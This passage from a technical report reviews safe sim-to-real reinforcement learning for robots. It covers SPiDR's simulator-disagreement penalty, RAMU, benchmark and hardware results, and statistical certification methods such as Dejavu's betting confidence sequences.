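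- **Minimum spread.** The n sampled next states lie at an average distance of at least c₀ from their own mean, where c₀ is greater than zero.

Then, with high probability,

W(p_ξ, p*) ≤ (2/c₀)·D + (4R/3 + 2c₀)·r + terms that shrink as n grows

The proof starts by independently drawing one next state from a simulator and one from the real system. The average distance between them is at least W and at most the sum of their average distances from the mean of the n samples. The real system's term in that sum is unobservable, but if the real distribution is close to the mixture, the term cannot be much larger than the mixture's spread, which can be estimated from the samples. The minimum spread then lets us replace an average distance with a variance.

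Only the first term on the right contains D. A large enough λ can still cover the other terms, because the minimum spread keeps D above c₀². That λ may be far larger than necessary.

Assuming limits on the state is reasonable for a machine with a finite workspace and a top speed, but the assumption about divergence is much stronger than it looks. W cannot exceed R, so the inequality is uninformative once r reaches 0.75. The divergence is infinite if the real system can produce an outcome that has zero probability under the mixture. This happens with the car whose brakes respond 0.3 s late, because no simulator keeps the speed constant after the brake command. The transfer bound still applies to that car, but the argument for replacing the distance with variance does not.

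The assumption can fail even when the real system lies within the range. If the simulators have no randomness and friction varies continuously, each simulator predicts exactly one next speed, and the mixture assigns probability zero to any exact speed. The divergence is then infinite for every simulator and for a real vehicle with f = 0.6. Adding a little noise to each simulated step makes the divergences finite. As and colleagues note that many real systems have noise in their motion and sensors.

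The terms that shrink with n are also a problem, because they grow with the number of possible states. For a system with 1,000 states and eight comparison simulators, they total about 200R at 95% confidence. Bringing them below R would take more than 50,000 comparison simulators. Eight were enough in the experiments, so the method works for reasons the proof does not cover.

### Braking with a penalty

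The vehicle that must stop within 10 m trains on friction between 0.4 and 0.8, and its simulator moves in steps of 0.01 s. At each braking step, the predicted speeds have a variance of about 0.00013 (m/s)², and the variance in position is negligible. An average simulated stop from 7.67 m/s, the highest safe speed on a floor with f = 0.3, takes 136 steps, so the penalties add up to about 0.0174λ.

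Keeping the vehicle to that speed requires λ = 276, so that the penalties add up to the 4.8 m that the smaller budget set aside in the previous section. For the car with late brakes on a floor with f = 0.6, the highest safe speed is 9.23 m/s, and λ = 119 is enough. The penalty can therefore compensate for an effect missing from every simulator if the simulators disagree about something else at the same moments. Here, uncertainty about friction slows the car enough to keep it safe despite the braking delay.

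The two are unrelated, though. Suppose the engineer measures the friction accurately and sets f = 0.6 in every simulator. The simulators now agree, so D is zero and λ has no effect. The vehicle drives at 10.85 m/s, which removes the margin that had covered the brake delay, and the car with late brakes needs 13.3 m to stop.

As and colleagues note that if the predicted next states collapse to a point, the variance underestimates any mismatch, and they introduce the minimum spread to rule this out. One of their own tasks seems to violate it. A motor moves a cart to swing up a pole, and the training simulators differ only in the strength of the motor, so they all predict the same motion when it is off. The test system's pole also differs in length, which changes how it swings whether or not the motor is running. The penalty does not reflect that difference when the motor is off, yet policies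 trained with the penalty stayed within budget on this task. With the motor on, the simulators disagree most when the pole is nearly upright, where a small error in the push matters most.

The penalty can also be large when the disagreement is harmless, because D measures only how far apart the predictions are. A disagreement about a joint in the middle of its travel adds as much penalty as an equal disagreement about a joint close to its limit. Queeney and Benosman's method distinguishes these cases because it sorts altered next states by their expected future cost.

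### How λ works in the three-state example

The three-state example from the previous section has γ = 0.9 and a budget of 5.4. The first action (the risky action) costs 5.4 in simulation and 6.3 on the real system. The second (the safe action) costs 4.5 in simulation and 5.4 on the real system.

States 1 and 2 are one unit apart, so the variance of the next state is the probability of one times the probability of the other. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the risky action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safe action. Nothing is uncertain after the first step, so the penalized costs are

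risky action: 5.4 + 0.24λ

safe action: 4.5 + 0.25λ

Any positive λ puts the risky action over the budget. The policy may choose at random, however, and reward is higher the more often it takes the risky action. If it does so with probability q, the constraint is

4.5 + 0.25λ + q·(0.9 − 0.01λ) ≤ 5.4

Training picks the largest q that satisfies this, and the real cost is then 5.4 + 0.9q.

| λ | Probability of the risky action | Real cost (budget 5.4) |
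|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.30 |
| 1.8 | 51% | 5.86 |
| 3.0 | 17% | 5.56 |
| 3.6 | 0% | 5.40 |
| Above 3.6 | No policy meets the constraint | |

Only λ = 3.6 gives a safe policy, because the safe action uses the whole real budget and leaves no room for error in λ. The violations just below 3.6 are small, and if the policy had to commit to one action, every positive λ up to 3.6 would lead to the safe one.

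The penalty is slightly larger for the safe action than for the risky one, when it should be smaller. All the simulators in this example have identical transition probabilities, so their sampled next states differ only because each simulator is random. D therefore mixes randomness within a system with uncertainty about which system it is. If D compared the simulators' average predictions instead, it would be zero here, and the penalty could not help.

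The distance-based penalty works better. Here γL·W is 0.9 for both actions, and adding it to the simulated costs gives exactly the real costs. λ·D equals 0.9 for both actions only if λ = 3.75, which leaves no feasible policy. The larger penalty in As and colleagues' theorem, 9, also leaves none. The constants in their proof are also a poor guide to λ. The spread in state 0 is at least 0.48, so the first term of their inequality alone would require λ = 9 × 2/0.48 = 37.5, which is about ten times too large.

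### Choosing λ and n in practice

The theory does not supply a usable λ, so As and colleagues recommend a three-step procedure:

1. Record D during training in simulation to find its rough size.
2. Choose a range of values for λ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. If the largest cost of one step is about 1, λ·D should be about 1 as well.
3. Train policies with these values and test them on the real system, beginning with the largest λ. Lower it until the real cost comes close to the budget.

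They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that the later trials only improve performance. They advise using prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is, to judge what is large enough. But b was impossible to compute because this same information about the real system is missing. Also, only the first trial is zero-shot. Each smaller λ produces a new policy, and a safe result at one value is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the next lower value is safe. In the three-state example, the second step suggests a λ of about 4, for which training finds no policy. An engineer who then lowers λ soon drops below 3.6, into unsafe values.

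A value of λ that works on one machine is a poor guide to the right value for another. The tests on the real race car used λ from 45 to 65, and 45 was enough to keep the cost within budget. For the four-legged robot, the values went up to only 0.1. Part of the reason is that D is a sum of squared quantities, so it depends on the units of the state. If the braking simulator reported speed in km/h, D would be 13 times larger and the right λ 13 times smaller. Halving the simulator's time step would divide the variance at each step by four and double the number of steps, so λ would have to double. A penalty based on the Wasserstein distance would total about the same at either time step.

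Within a single task, λ can need less careful tuning. In a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that λ = 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength they tried, though it reduced the reward somewhat. On the same task, with another learning algorithm and Sauté RL as the solver, λ = 0.01 was enough. They point out that Sauté RL also makes the policy more cautious, so the right λ depends on the solver as well as on the sim-to-real gap.

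The number of comparison simulators, n, is easier to set. With n = 1 there is nothing to compare, so the penalty is zero. As and colleagues tried values from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. The cost stayed within budget on all three when n was at least 8, and raising n further had little effect on the reward. Training took only slightly longer for n up to 32. A small n makes the penalty slightly too low. If the variance is computed as the average squared distance from the sample mean, as in their proof, eight samples underestimate it by one eighth on average. A slightly larger λ corrects this.

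A high λ or a wide randomization range can make the policy too cautious. Doubling the width of a uniform range quadruples the variance of that parameter, so the penalty can grow much faster than the range. Han and Feng group SPiDR with methods that can produce overly conservative policies and perform poorly because they focus on the worst case. As and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may avoid states that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and that the theorem doesn't limit how much reward is lost. If no policy meets the penalized constraint, they suggest improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

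*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) addresses safe learning after deployment. It uses SPiDR to train a cautious starting policy in simulation, then improves that policy in the target environment with its own algorithm, SOOPER. In simulated transfer tasks, SOOPER reached nearly optimal performance without breaking the constraint during learning. A λ that is too high then reduces reward only at the start, but one that is too low still makes the starting policy unsafe.

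## Tests on benchmarks and robots

SPiDR's penalty may be too small, and an averaged constraint guarantees little about any one machine, but either could still work well in practice. Experiments can show how often plain domain randomization breaks a constraint and how much reward more cautious methods lose. In most of these experiments, the "real" system is a second simulator. This lets researchers run many tests and know exactly how the two systems differ, but the tests can't reveal errors that both simulators share.

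### Changing one parameter at a time

In 2023, Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU, the risk-averse method described earlier, on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety limits. In one task, a cart swings up a pole. In the other four, a two-legged or four-legged robot walks or runs. A step breaks the safety limit if the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track, a joint of the two-legged robot moves too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bends too far. A policy may break the limit in up to 100 of the 1,000 steps in each run.

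Five policies were trained for each method and task, then tested on systems that differed from the training simulator in one parameter. The pole's length changed by up to 25%, the two-legged robot's torso length by up to two thirds, and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to 50%.

The comparison included two versions of domain randomization. One varied the same parameter as the tests did, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different parameter, either the mass of the pole or the friction under the robot's feet. The table gives reward and cost relative to policies trained in a single simulator.

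| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomization, same parameter as the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with risk aversion | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that sometimes takes over the controls | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

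Plain randomization helped a lot when the engineer varied the right parameter, and hardly at all otherwise. Even with the right parameter, about a quarter of the tests exceeded the safety limit. Half of the test range lay outside the training range, so some of those failures may have happened because training didn't cover the tested values, and others because training averaged over simulators.

RAMU did slightly better without knowing which parameter would change. Most of its gain over training on a single simulator came from distorting the recorded transitions, since the version that used a plain average instead of risk aversion already passed 74% of the tests. Risk aversion added six percentage points and cut the cost by another quarter.

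The four-point gap between RAMU and the better version of randomization is weak evidence. Each method had 25 trained policies, so a single policy passing all its tests instead of failing them all would account for the whole gap. The difference in average cost, 0.51 against 0.72, is more substantial.

RAMU's more cautious policies earned about 5% less reward than those from the better version of randomization, but still more than policies trained in a single simulator. The loss may be larger on other tasks, because Queeney and Benosman chose safety limits that conflicted little with reward. For each limit, they considered four levels of strictness and chose the strictest at which a constrained policy could match the reward of an unconstrained one, or the level with the smallest loss if none could. In two of the tasks, they also tried distortions of different sizes, and larger ones made the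 policies safer but reduced their reward. They used these results, which came from the test systems, to help choose the size for the main experiments. An engineer preparing a first deployment would not have such results.

### Changes that training left out

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with plain randomization and RAMU on six simulated tasks. Four come from the Real-World RL Suite, one is a navigation task with hazards and loose objects, and one is a simulated race car. In the first five, training varied the strength of some motors, and the test systems also changed parameters that training had held fixed. For example, a human-like robot trained with varying hip motors and then had to walk with different knee motors and floor friction. The race car's training and test simulators use different equations. Only the test simulator includes the forces between tyres and ground and a detailed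 motor model.

Plain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded the budget on all six tasks, while SPiDR stayed within it on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the suite but exceeded the budget on the race car.

The six failures out of six are not directly comparable with the 76% pass rate in the earlier study, because every test system here contained a change that randomization had not prepared the policy for. The closer comparison is with randomization of the wrong parameter, which passed 55% of Queeney and Benosman's tests. Both studies show that plain randomization is unreliable when the real system differs from the simulators in an unexpected way, but neither measures how often this happens.

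Policies for the simulated race car still broke the constraint when As and colleagues randomized more widely over a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive. They increased its range in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. All the ranges have the same midpoint, so each step adds slow cars as well as fast ones, and their costs can offset each other in the average. As and colleagues accept that a wider range may improve safety on other problems.

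They also checked whether the disagreement penalty was large enough, which their theory could not guarantee. For each task, they compared the total penalty during training with the difference in cost between the training and test systems. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only barely for the humanoid robot. This supports the method on these tasks, but an engineer could not run the check before the first deployment because it requires the cost on the test system.

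### A race car and a four-legged robot

The same paper reports tests on two physical machines. The first is a remote-controlled race car that must reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle adds a cost that grows with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena adds a cost of 1 per step. The second is a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that follows commands to walk and turn. Each step adds a cost of 1 if any joint goes beyond 75% of its limit in either direction, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other. This threshold leaves some slack, so exceeding the cost budget doesn't necessarily damage the robot.

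For each method, As and colleagues trained policies from five random starting points and tested each policy in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with plain randomization met the constraint in simulation but broke it on both machines, by a margin the researchers call dramatic. SPiDR's policies met it on both machines. The researchers repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm and got the same result.

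On these robots, SPiDR's caution reduced reward little, if at all. The car earned more reward with SPiDR than with plain randomization, because the policies from plain randomization drove so fast that they often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality.

On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. This is a weak comparison of the two ideas, though, because RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in one simulator with no randomization, whereas the procedure for choosing SPiDR's λ included trials on the real machines. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with randomization, but they did not test this.

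A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. On the real car, policies trained with budgets of 7.5 and 0 had lower costs than before but still exceeded the limit. With a budget of 0, however, the solver failed to find a policy that met the constraint in simulation. A smaller budget protects the real system only if the policy keeps to it during training, so this result shows a practical difficulty and does not contradict the transfer bound.

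### What caution costs

Han and Feng tested SPiDR independently, as a baseline for their own method. They used the simulated navigation and driving tasks mentioned earlier, with budgets of 10 and 20. They evaluated each method in 64 new environments, many outside the training range.

| Method | Navigation cost | Navigation reward | Driving cost | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
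| Plain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |

In the navigation task, plain randomization had a cost of 9.6 in training and nearly four times that in the new environments. It did worse than training in a single simulator. Han and Feng do not establish the cause, but one possible reason is that very broad randomization can add unsolvable scenarios and make training less stable, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns.

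SPiDR reduced the navigation cost by 69% compared with plain randomization, but it also reduced the reward by 48%, and its cost still slightly exceeded the budget. Han and Feng observed that its agent sometimes stopped moving altogether to avoid costs. A larger λ would probably have brought the cost within budget but reduced the reward further. The driving rewards varied so much between runs, with spreads of 175 to 276 for these four methods, that it is hard to tell how much reward was lost to caution there.

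The adversarial method was unsafe and earned little reward in the navigation task. This result is a poor test of worst-case planning, because the method's adversary disturbed the policy's observations, while the test environments changed the dynamics.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 algorithms on 220 altered versions of simulated tasks, scoring them by reward. These are not the Chen and Hu who proved the theorems on memory. A version of plain randomization scored best when the dynamics changed or actions arrived late, so the method can do well at completing tasks despite its weakness on constraints.

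In one additional test, a robot arm had to open a drawer while keeping its joints away from their limits. Plain randomization and SPiDR both scored 99.6% on the task, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes and plain randomization in none. This difference counts less against plain randomization than it seems to, because that policy was trained for reward alone, without any constraint. The test shows that a policy can perform the task well while exceeding the cost budget in every episode, but it does not compare SPiDR with training under an averaged constraint. Laixi Shi, a co-author of the paper reporting this test, also worked on SPiDR.

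How much safety reduces reward also depends on how training enforces it. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor past four wide cylinders to a goal. With a fixed weight of 16 on the collision penalty, the drone hit an obstacle in 8.7% of flights and reached the goal in 68%. Doubling the weight to 32 reduced collisions to 0.3% of flights, but the drone reached the goal in only 19%. When the algorithm adjusted the weight during training, the drone collided in 0.4% of flights and always reached the goal. A researcher who compared a new method only with the fixed weight of 32 could easily overestimate how much safety lowers the success rate on this task.

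### A quadrotor in a second simulator

Tan and colleagues then moved their policy to other systems without further training. In training, they had randomized the obstacle positions and the start of each flight, but they describe no randomization of the drone's physics. The study therefore shows what can happen to a constrained policy trained on many scenes but only one set of dynamics.

Their constraint also differs from the limit on total cost used so far in this report. It limits a smoothed maximum of the cost over each flight and over the batch of flights, so one close approach to an obstacle counts heavily even if the rest of the flight is safe. A summed cost could stay low despite a brief collision if the rest of the flight were safe.

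The second simulator, Gazebo, had more detailed dynamics and ran separate flight-control software. Across 100 flights, the deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm in the training simulator and 18.8 mm in Gazebo, where the worst was 97.1 mm. Tan and colleagues think the likely causes are noise and differences in the low-level controller.

Part of the problem existed before the transfer. The limit on the constraint score was 0.35 in training, but these flights averaged 0.669 in the training simulator and 0.863 in Gazebo. Meeting the constraint on average over the training scenes did not ensure that the policy met it on the test scenes, even with identical physics.

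On a physical quadrotor, the policy flew a tenth of the same test cases with no incursions. It then flew a continuous circuit of 12 legs around a cluster of four obstacles, reaching every goal but crossing one obstacle's boundary by 8 cm on one leg. The physical obstacles were stand-ins for the exact cylinders that the policy perceived, so an incursion did not necessarily mean a crash. A rotor could also strike an obstacle while the recorded clearance was still positive, because the study's training simulator and its definition of a collision use the drone's centre of mass.

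Tan and colleagues suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles to allow for the differences between simulators. This tightens the constraint during training, as a smaller budget does. A margin of 97.1 mm would have covered all 100 flights in Gazebo and the 8 cm incursion on the real drone. But if future flights resemble those 100, the next one still has about a 1% chance of going deeper than the worst of them. A margin measured between two simulators also cannot account for an effect that both leave out.

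### How much a few clean trials show

The trials on physical machines are the most relevant evidence, and there are few of them. Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of runs and that runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

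| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean trials of one policy on the race car would therefore be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and ten on the Go1 with a rate as high as 26%. On their project page, As and colleagues report costs from five policies with several runs each. If all 25 runs on the car and all 50 on the Go1 had been clean, these limits would fall to 11% and 6%. But the lower limits would apply to the average failure rate across policies produced by the training method, and the one policy an owner runs on their robot may be worse than average.

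It is also optimistic to assume the runs were independent, because the car started each one from roughly the same place in the same arena. Repeating such a run tests the policy against sensor noise and small variations in the start, but it gives almost no evidence of how the policy would handle a different floor or a worn tyre.

The formula applies to failures in single runs, but the constraint limits the expected cost, so five runs can average within budget even if some of them failed. Rare, severe failures are especially easy to miss. If one run in 20 ends in a serious crash, five runs will contain no such crash 77% of the time.

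A few trials can provide much more information about danger than about safety. If a policy fails in five runs out of five, the same reasoning puts its failure rate at 55% or more. The same experiments therefore give stronger evidence that plain randomization can break constraints on real machines than that SPiDR keeps them.

More trials would narrow the limits, but each run of an untested policy can cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. Tangri and Calliess avoid running the new policy at this stage by testing it on recorded runs of the policy already in use.

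## The case for testing on the real system before deployment

All the approaches so far try to make training produce a safe policy. Tangri and Calliess argue that training can only produce a candidate, and that the decision to deploy it needs evidence about that policy on that specific system. They write that engineers currently either rely on unquantified judgment or run trials of the very policy whose safety is in doubt. Kim and colleagues point out that a robot arm can place objects accurately on hardware while exceeding its force limits, so task success is not enough to show that a policy is safe.

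### Certificates from simulation

Evidence about a finished policy is easiest to get from the simulator. Statistical model checking runs the policy in randomly drawn scenarios and uses the number of failures to bound the failure probability. Bounding it at 1% takes 299 scenarios without a violation at 95% confidence, or 459 at 99%, by the formula for clean trials given earlier.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo build this check into training:

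1. Start with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, according to an approximate model.
2. Train a neural policy on a few scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. Test the policy on fresh scenarios from the whole region. If any fail, add them to the training scenarios, retrain, and start the test again from zero.
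4. When a policy passes, widen the region in one direction and repeat. If no policy passes on the wider region, go back to the last one that did and stop widening in that direction.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these figures are volumes, both correspond to widening each dimension by about 57% on average, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because it has twelve state variables while the cart has four.

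None of the four reinforcement learning methods in the comparison passed the check, although all used domain randomization. Even in the small starting regions, their policies broke a constraint in 3% to 14% of scenarios with the cart and 5% to 48% of those with the quadrotor. The comparison favours the new method because it trains on its own failures until none remain, while the others optimize averages.

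Testing again after every failure weakens the certificate somewhat. At 99% confidence, a policy that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios still has almost a 1% chance of passing. If training produced 50 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passed would be about 39%.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers only the scenarios the engineer samples. Here the scenarios vary the starting state and, in one version, add noise to the observations and actions. Varying friction as well would help only within the chosen range. The braking vehicle planned for the worst case over f from 0.4 to 0.8 would pass every test in that range but still break its limit at f = 0.3.

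Curcio and colleagues got good results on hardware. On the physical cart, the noise-trained policy settled within 86 steps (1.7 seconds) in all six test conditions, three of them with a powerful fan running. The linear controller took more than 900 steps in five of the six. With the fan on, the neural policies also flew the physical quadrotor around its course, but the linear controller failed to. Curcio and colleagues compared speed and accuracy in these tests but did not report a violation rate.

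A verified policy can still fail in a different simulator. The policies from the first stage of training had passed verification on the small starting region, but neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that transfer requires a large verified region, and they propose using its size to measure readiness. That is plausible, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on more scenarios, so region size may not explain the difference in transfer. The researchers leave a tighter link between verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

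### Testing a candidate on another policy's data

Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, takes its evidence from the real system without running the new policy there. It requires an incumbent, meaning a policy that already operates safely on the real system, and tests possible replacements as follows:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the incumbent, and then freeze it.
2. Record runs of the incumbent on the real system.
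3. Reweight the costs in those runs to estimate what the candidate would have incurred.
4. Compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected real cost. If the bound is within the budget d, the candidate becomes the new incumbent.
5. Otherwise record more runs and check again. If the data allowance runs out first, refuse the candidate and train another.

The reweighting in step 3 is called importance sampling. Suppose the real floor has f = 0.4, so a stop from 8 m/s takes 8.2 m and a stop from 9 m/s takes 10.3 m. Every stop longer than 10 m has a cost of 1, and shorter stops have a cost of 0. The incumbent randomly chooses 9 m/s for 20% of its stops, so its average cost is 0.2. The candidate would choose 9 m/s for 40%. Each fast stop in the log therefore counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times, and each slow stop counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. The reweighted average cost is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which matches the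 candidate's average cost even though the candidate has never driven the vehicle.

For a run with many actions, the weights multiply:

C(π′, p*) = E[ Σ γᵗ · wₜ · cₜ ]

where wₜ is the product of π′(a|s)/π(a|s) over all steps up to t, π is the incumbent and π′ the candidate. The average is over real runs of the incumbent. The formula needs no model of the real dynamics. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and both policies face the same transition probabilities, so these cancel in the ratio. Only the action probabilities remain, and the engineer knows those for both policies.

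Long runs can produce weights so large that a few runs dominate the estimate. For example, a run with ten fast stops in a row would count 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. Dejavu therefore clips each cumulative weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. Clipping can lower the estimated cost but never raise it, which could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the safety theorem assumes that no weight ever reaches the clip. Because recorded runs are finite, the method also adds the largest cost that could follow after each one ends.

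### Betting that the candidate is safe

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An engineer who checks it after every batch and stops as soon as the result is favourable will approve too many unsafe policies. Dejavu avoids this with a *betting confidence sequence*, which remains valid however often the engineer checks it.

It works like a gamble against the claim that the candidate's average cost is at least m. Scale the costs so that each run costs between 0 and 1, and start with a capital of 1. After each run with cost Y, multiply the capital by

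1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the run. Cheap runs increase the capital and expensive ones reduce it. If the claim is true, the capital does not grow on average, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Capital of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the claim is false.

With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.625, the largest bet Dejavu permits, a run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.125, and a run with the maximum cost halves it. At α = 5%, the capital has to reach 20, which takes 26 consecutive runs without cost. The upper bound in step 4 is the highest value of m that the gamble has not yet ruled out.

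A system that receives regular updates needs many such tests, and even a small error rate adds up. Dejavu divides a total failure budget α among them. The first incumbent's tests get half of it, the next incumbent's a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on, in a series that sums to α. When a candidate passes, the share used for its test carries over to the next incumbent. This is legitimate because a share is lost only if the policy it approved was unsafe. After a refusal, the next candidate can reuse the recorded runs. The theorem states that

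P(any deployed policy ever has an expected real cost above d) ≤ α₀ + α

for any number of updates, where α₀ is the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe.

### What simulator errors change

Dejavu uses the simulator only to produce candidates. If the simulator leaves out a brake delay, the real car's recorded stops still include it, so the cost estimate reflects it too. The test therefore remains valid even with a bad simulator, though time may be wasted.

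Training over simulators wastes testing time when it produces candidates that are unsafe or only just safe. The number of runs needed to approve a candidate depends on its slack, which is the budget minus the candidate's cost on the real system. Halving the slack roughly doubles that number if the range of the weighted costs matters more, and roughly quadruples it if their variance does. An unsafe candidate has negative slack, so more data makes its approval less likely.

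Engineers may not use runs of the current incumbent to train or choose a candidate, because the same runs could then make the candidate look safe by chance. If they fit the simulator to real data, as the Bayesian approach recommends, they must use other data, such as the logs of earlier incumbents.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each. The "real" system was again a second simulator, deliberately less favourable than the one used for training.

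| Task | What costs 1 per step | Budget | How the target system differed | Target steps used by Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, less mass and damping | 9.57 million |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, actions one step late | 8.65 million |
| Icy grid | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

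Dejavu kept the total failure probability within the set limit of 10% on all three tasks. CPO, which learns directly on the target system, earned the highest rewards but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget. HCPI, an older method that also tests each candidate on recorded data, was safe but hardly improved on its first policy. SPiDR was also safe but earned lower rewards than Dejavu.

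SPiDR used no target data in its final training runs, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight λ for each task by trying several values on target systems. The data totals do not include those trials. SPiDR's own procedure suggested starting values of 7, 0.66 and 120, and Tangri and Calliess chose 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With the suggested value, no policy on the icy grid could meet the penalized constraint. They had set Dejavu's corresponding parameters on a different benchmark.

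The results are weaker support for the theorem than they appear. Even if none of 20 runs had led to an unsafe deployment, the failure rate could still be 14%. The assumption about clipping also failed in every task. Without clipping, the weights average 1, but the clipped weights averaged 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for navigation and 0.98 for the icy grid. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the runner's cost could be underestimated by as much as 20, against a budget of 5. The true error was probably much smaller, since clipping matters least early in a run, when costs count most. But because the assumption failed, the stated 10% limit doesn't strictly apply to these experiments. The evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes from evaluating them separately.

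The main practical drawback, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge, is the amount of data needed. On the runner task, even a candidate with no cost in any weighted run would need at least 427 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. A robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 53 hours for the 9.57 million steps in the table. That is a long time for an experiment but not for a machine that works every day, because the incumbent collects the data while doing its ordinary job.

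### Where the test does not apply

The incumbent's log only covers actions that the incumbent sometimes takes. If the incumbent never drives faster than 8 m/s, reweighting the log cannot show what happens at 9 m/s. Many conventional controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so an engineer would have to add randomness before Dejavu could use their data, and adding it carries its own risks.

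Large changes are also hard to approve in one step. If two policies differ by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.001 per step, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 1.4 after 1,000 steps, which exceeds the clipping level of 1. Dejavu penalizes candidates for moving away from the incumbent, so it improves a policy through a series of small updates.

The theorem also assumes independent runs from a fixed distribution of starting states, on a system that doesn't change. A vehicle approved for 8.86 m/s at f = 0.4 would need 11.4 m to stop once worn tyres had reduced f to 0.35, and its certificate would be out of date. Tangri and Calliess list changing systems and continuous operation without resets as future work. *Physical AI* warns more generally that success in tests under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

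Most importantly for domain randomization, Dejavu does not solve first contact, because a team with a new robot has no incumbent.

### Certifying the first policy

Tangri and Calliess answer that the first policy can be certified on its own real runs. The betting method works as before, and the data needs no reweighting because the policy under test produced it. In the experiments, the first policies for the runner and the navigation task each supplied 256 runs for this purpose.

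Those runs test a policy whose safety is in doubt, the practice Dejavu is meant to replace. For the runner's budget, certifying the policy at the chosen level of 2.5% takes more than 140 runs, even if none of them incurs any safety cost. The risk may be acceptable when a violation means that a joint has moved past a cautious threshold, but not when a single violation can destroy the machine or injure someone.

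The first policy can at least be very cautious. For the runner and the navigation task, Tangri and Calliess trained it with simulated budgets of 0.5 and 1, far below the real budgets of 5 and 8. They chose these values by testing two options on the least favourable target system in the range, but a team facing a new robot would not have that information. SPiDR or a worst-case method could instead supply the first policy, which Dejavu would then improve.

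Engineers can also make the first real trials less dangerous. For example, a vehicle that must stop before a wall can practise on the same floor with the wall removed. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), by Hsu, Ren and colleagues, formalizes the use of a lab stage between simulation and deployment. It trains one policy to perform the task and another as a backup. The backup policy is trained with a Bellman equation for safety, which evaluates whether the system can still avoid failure from a given state. As the task policy explores in the lab, a supervisor replaces its unsafe actions with the backup's.

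*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses PAC-Bayes theory to calculate a lower bound on expected performance for the step from the lab to the real world. Such bounds apply to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so they account for the limited number of lab environments tried, but not for a systematic difference between the lab and the place where the robot will work.

*SafeAPT* (2022), by Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, starts with a varied collection of policies trained in simulation, which the robot tries one at a time. The method first predicts each policy's reward and safety from simulated experience, then updates these predictions after each real trial. It next selects the most promising policy that it predicts to be safe. It found good policies within a few minutes of real operation. It keeps safety violations low during those minutes but does not rule them out.

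### Detecting trouble during operation

A monitor that checks whether the system behaves as expected can complement a test before deployment. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* pairs randomization with such a check. The braking vehicle could monitor its own deceleration. Full braking slows it by at least 3.9 m/s each second on every training floor, but by only 2.9 m/s at f = 0.3.

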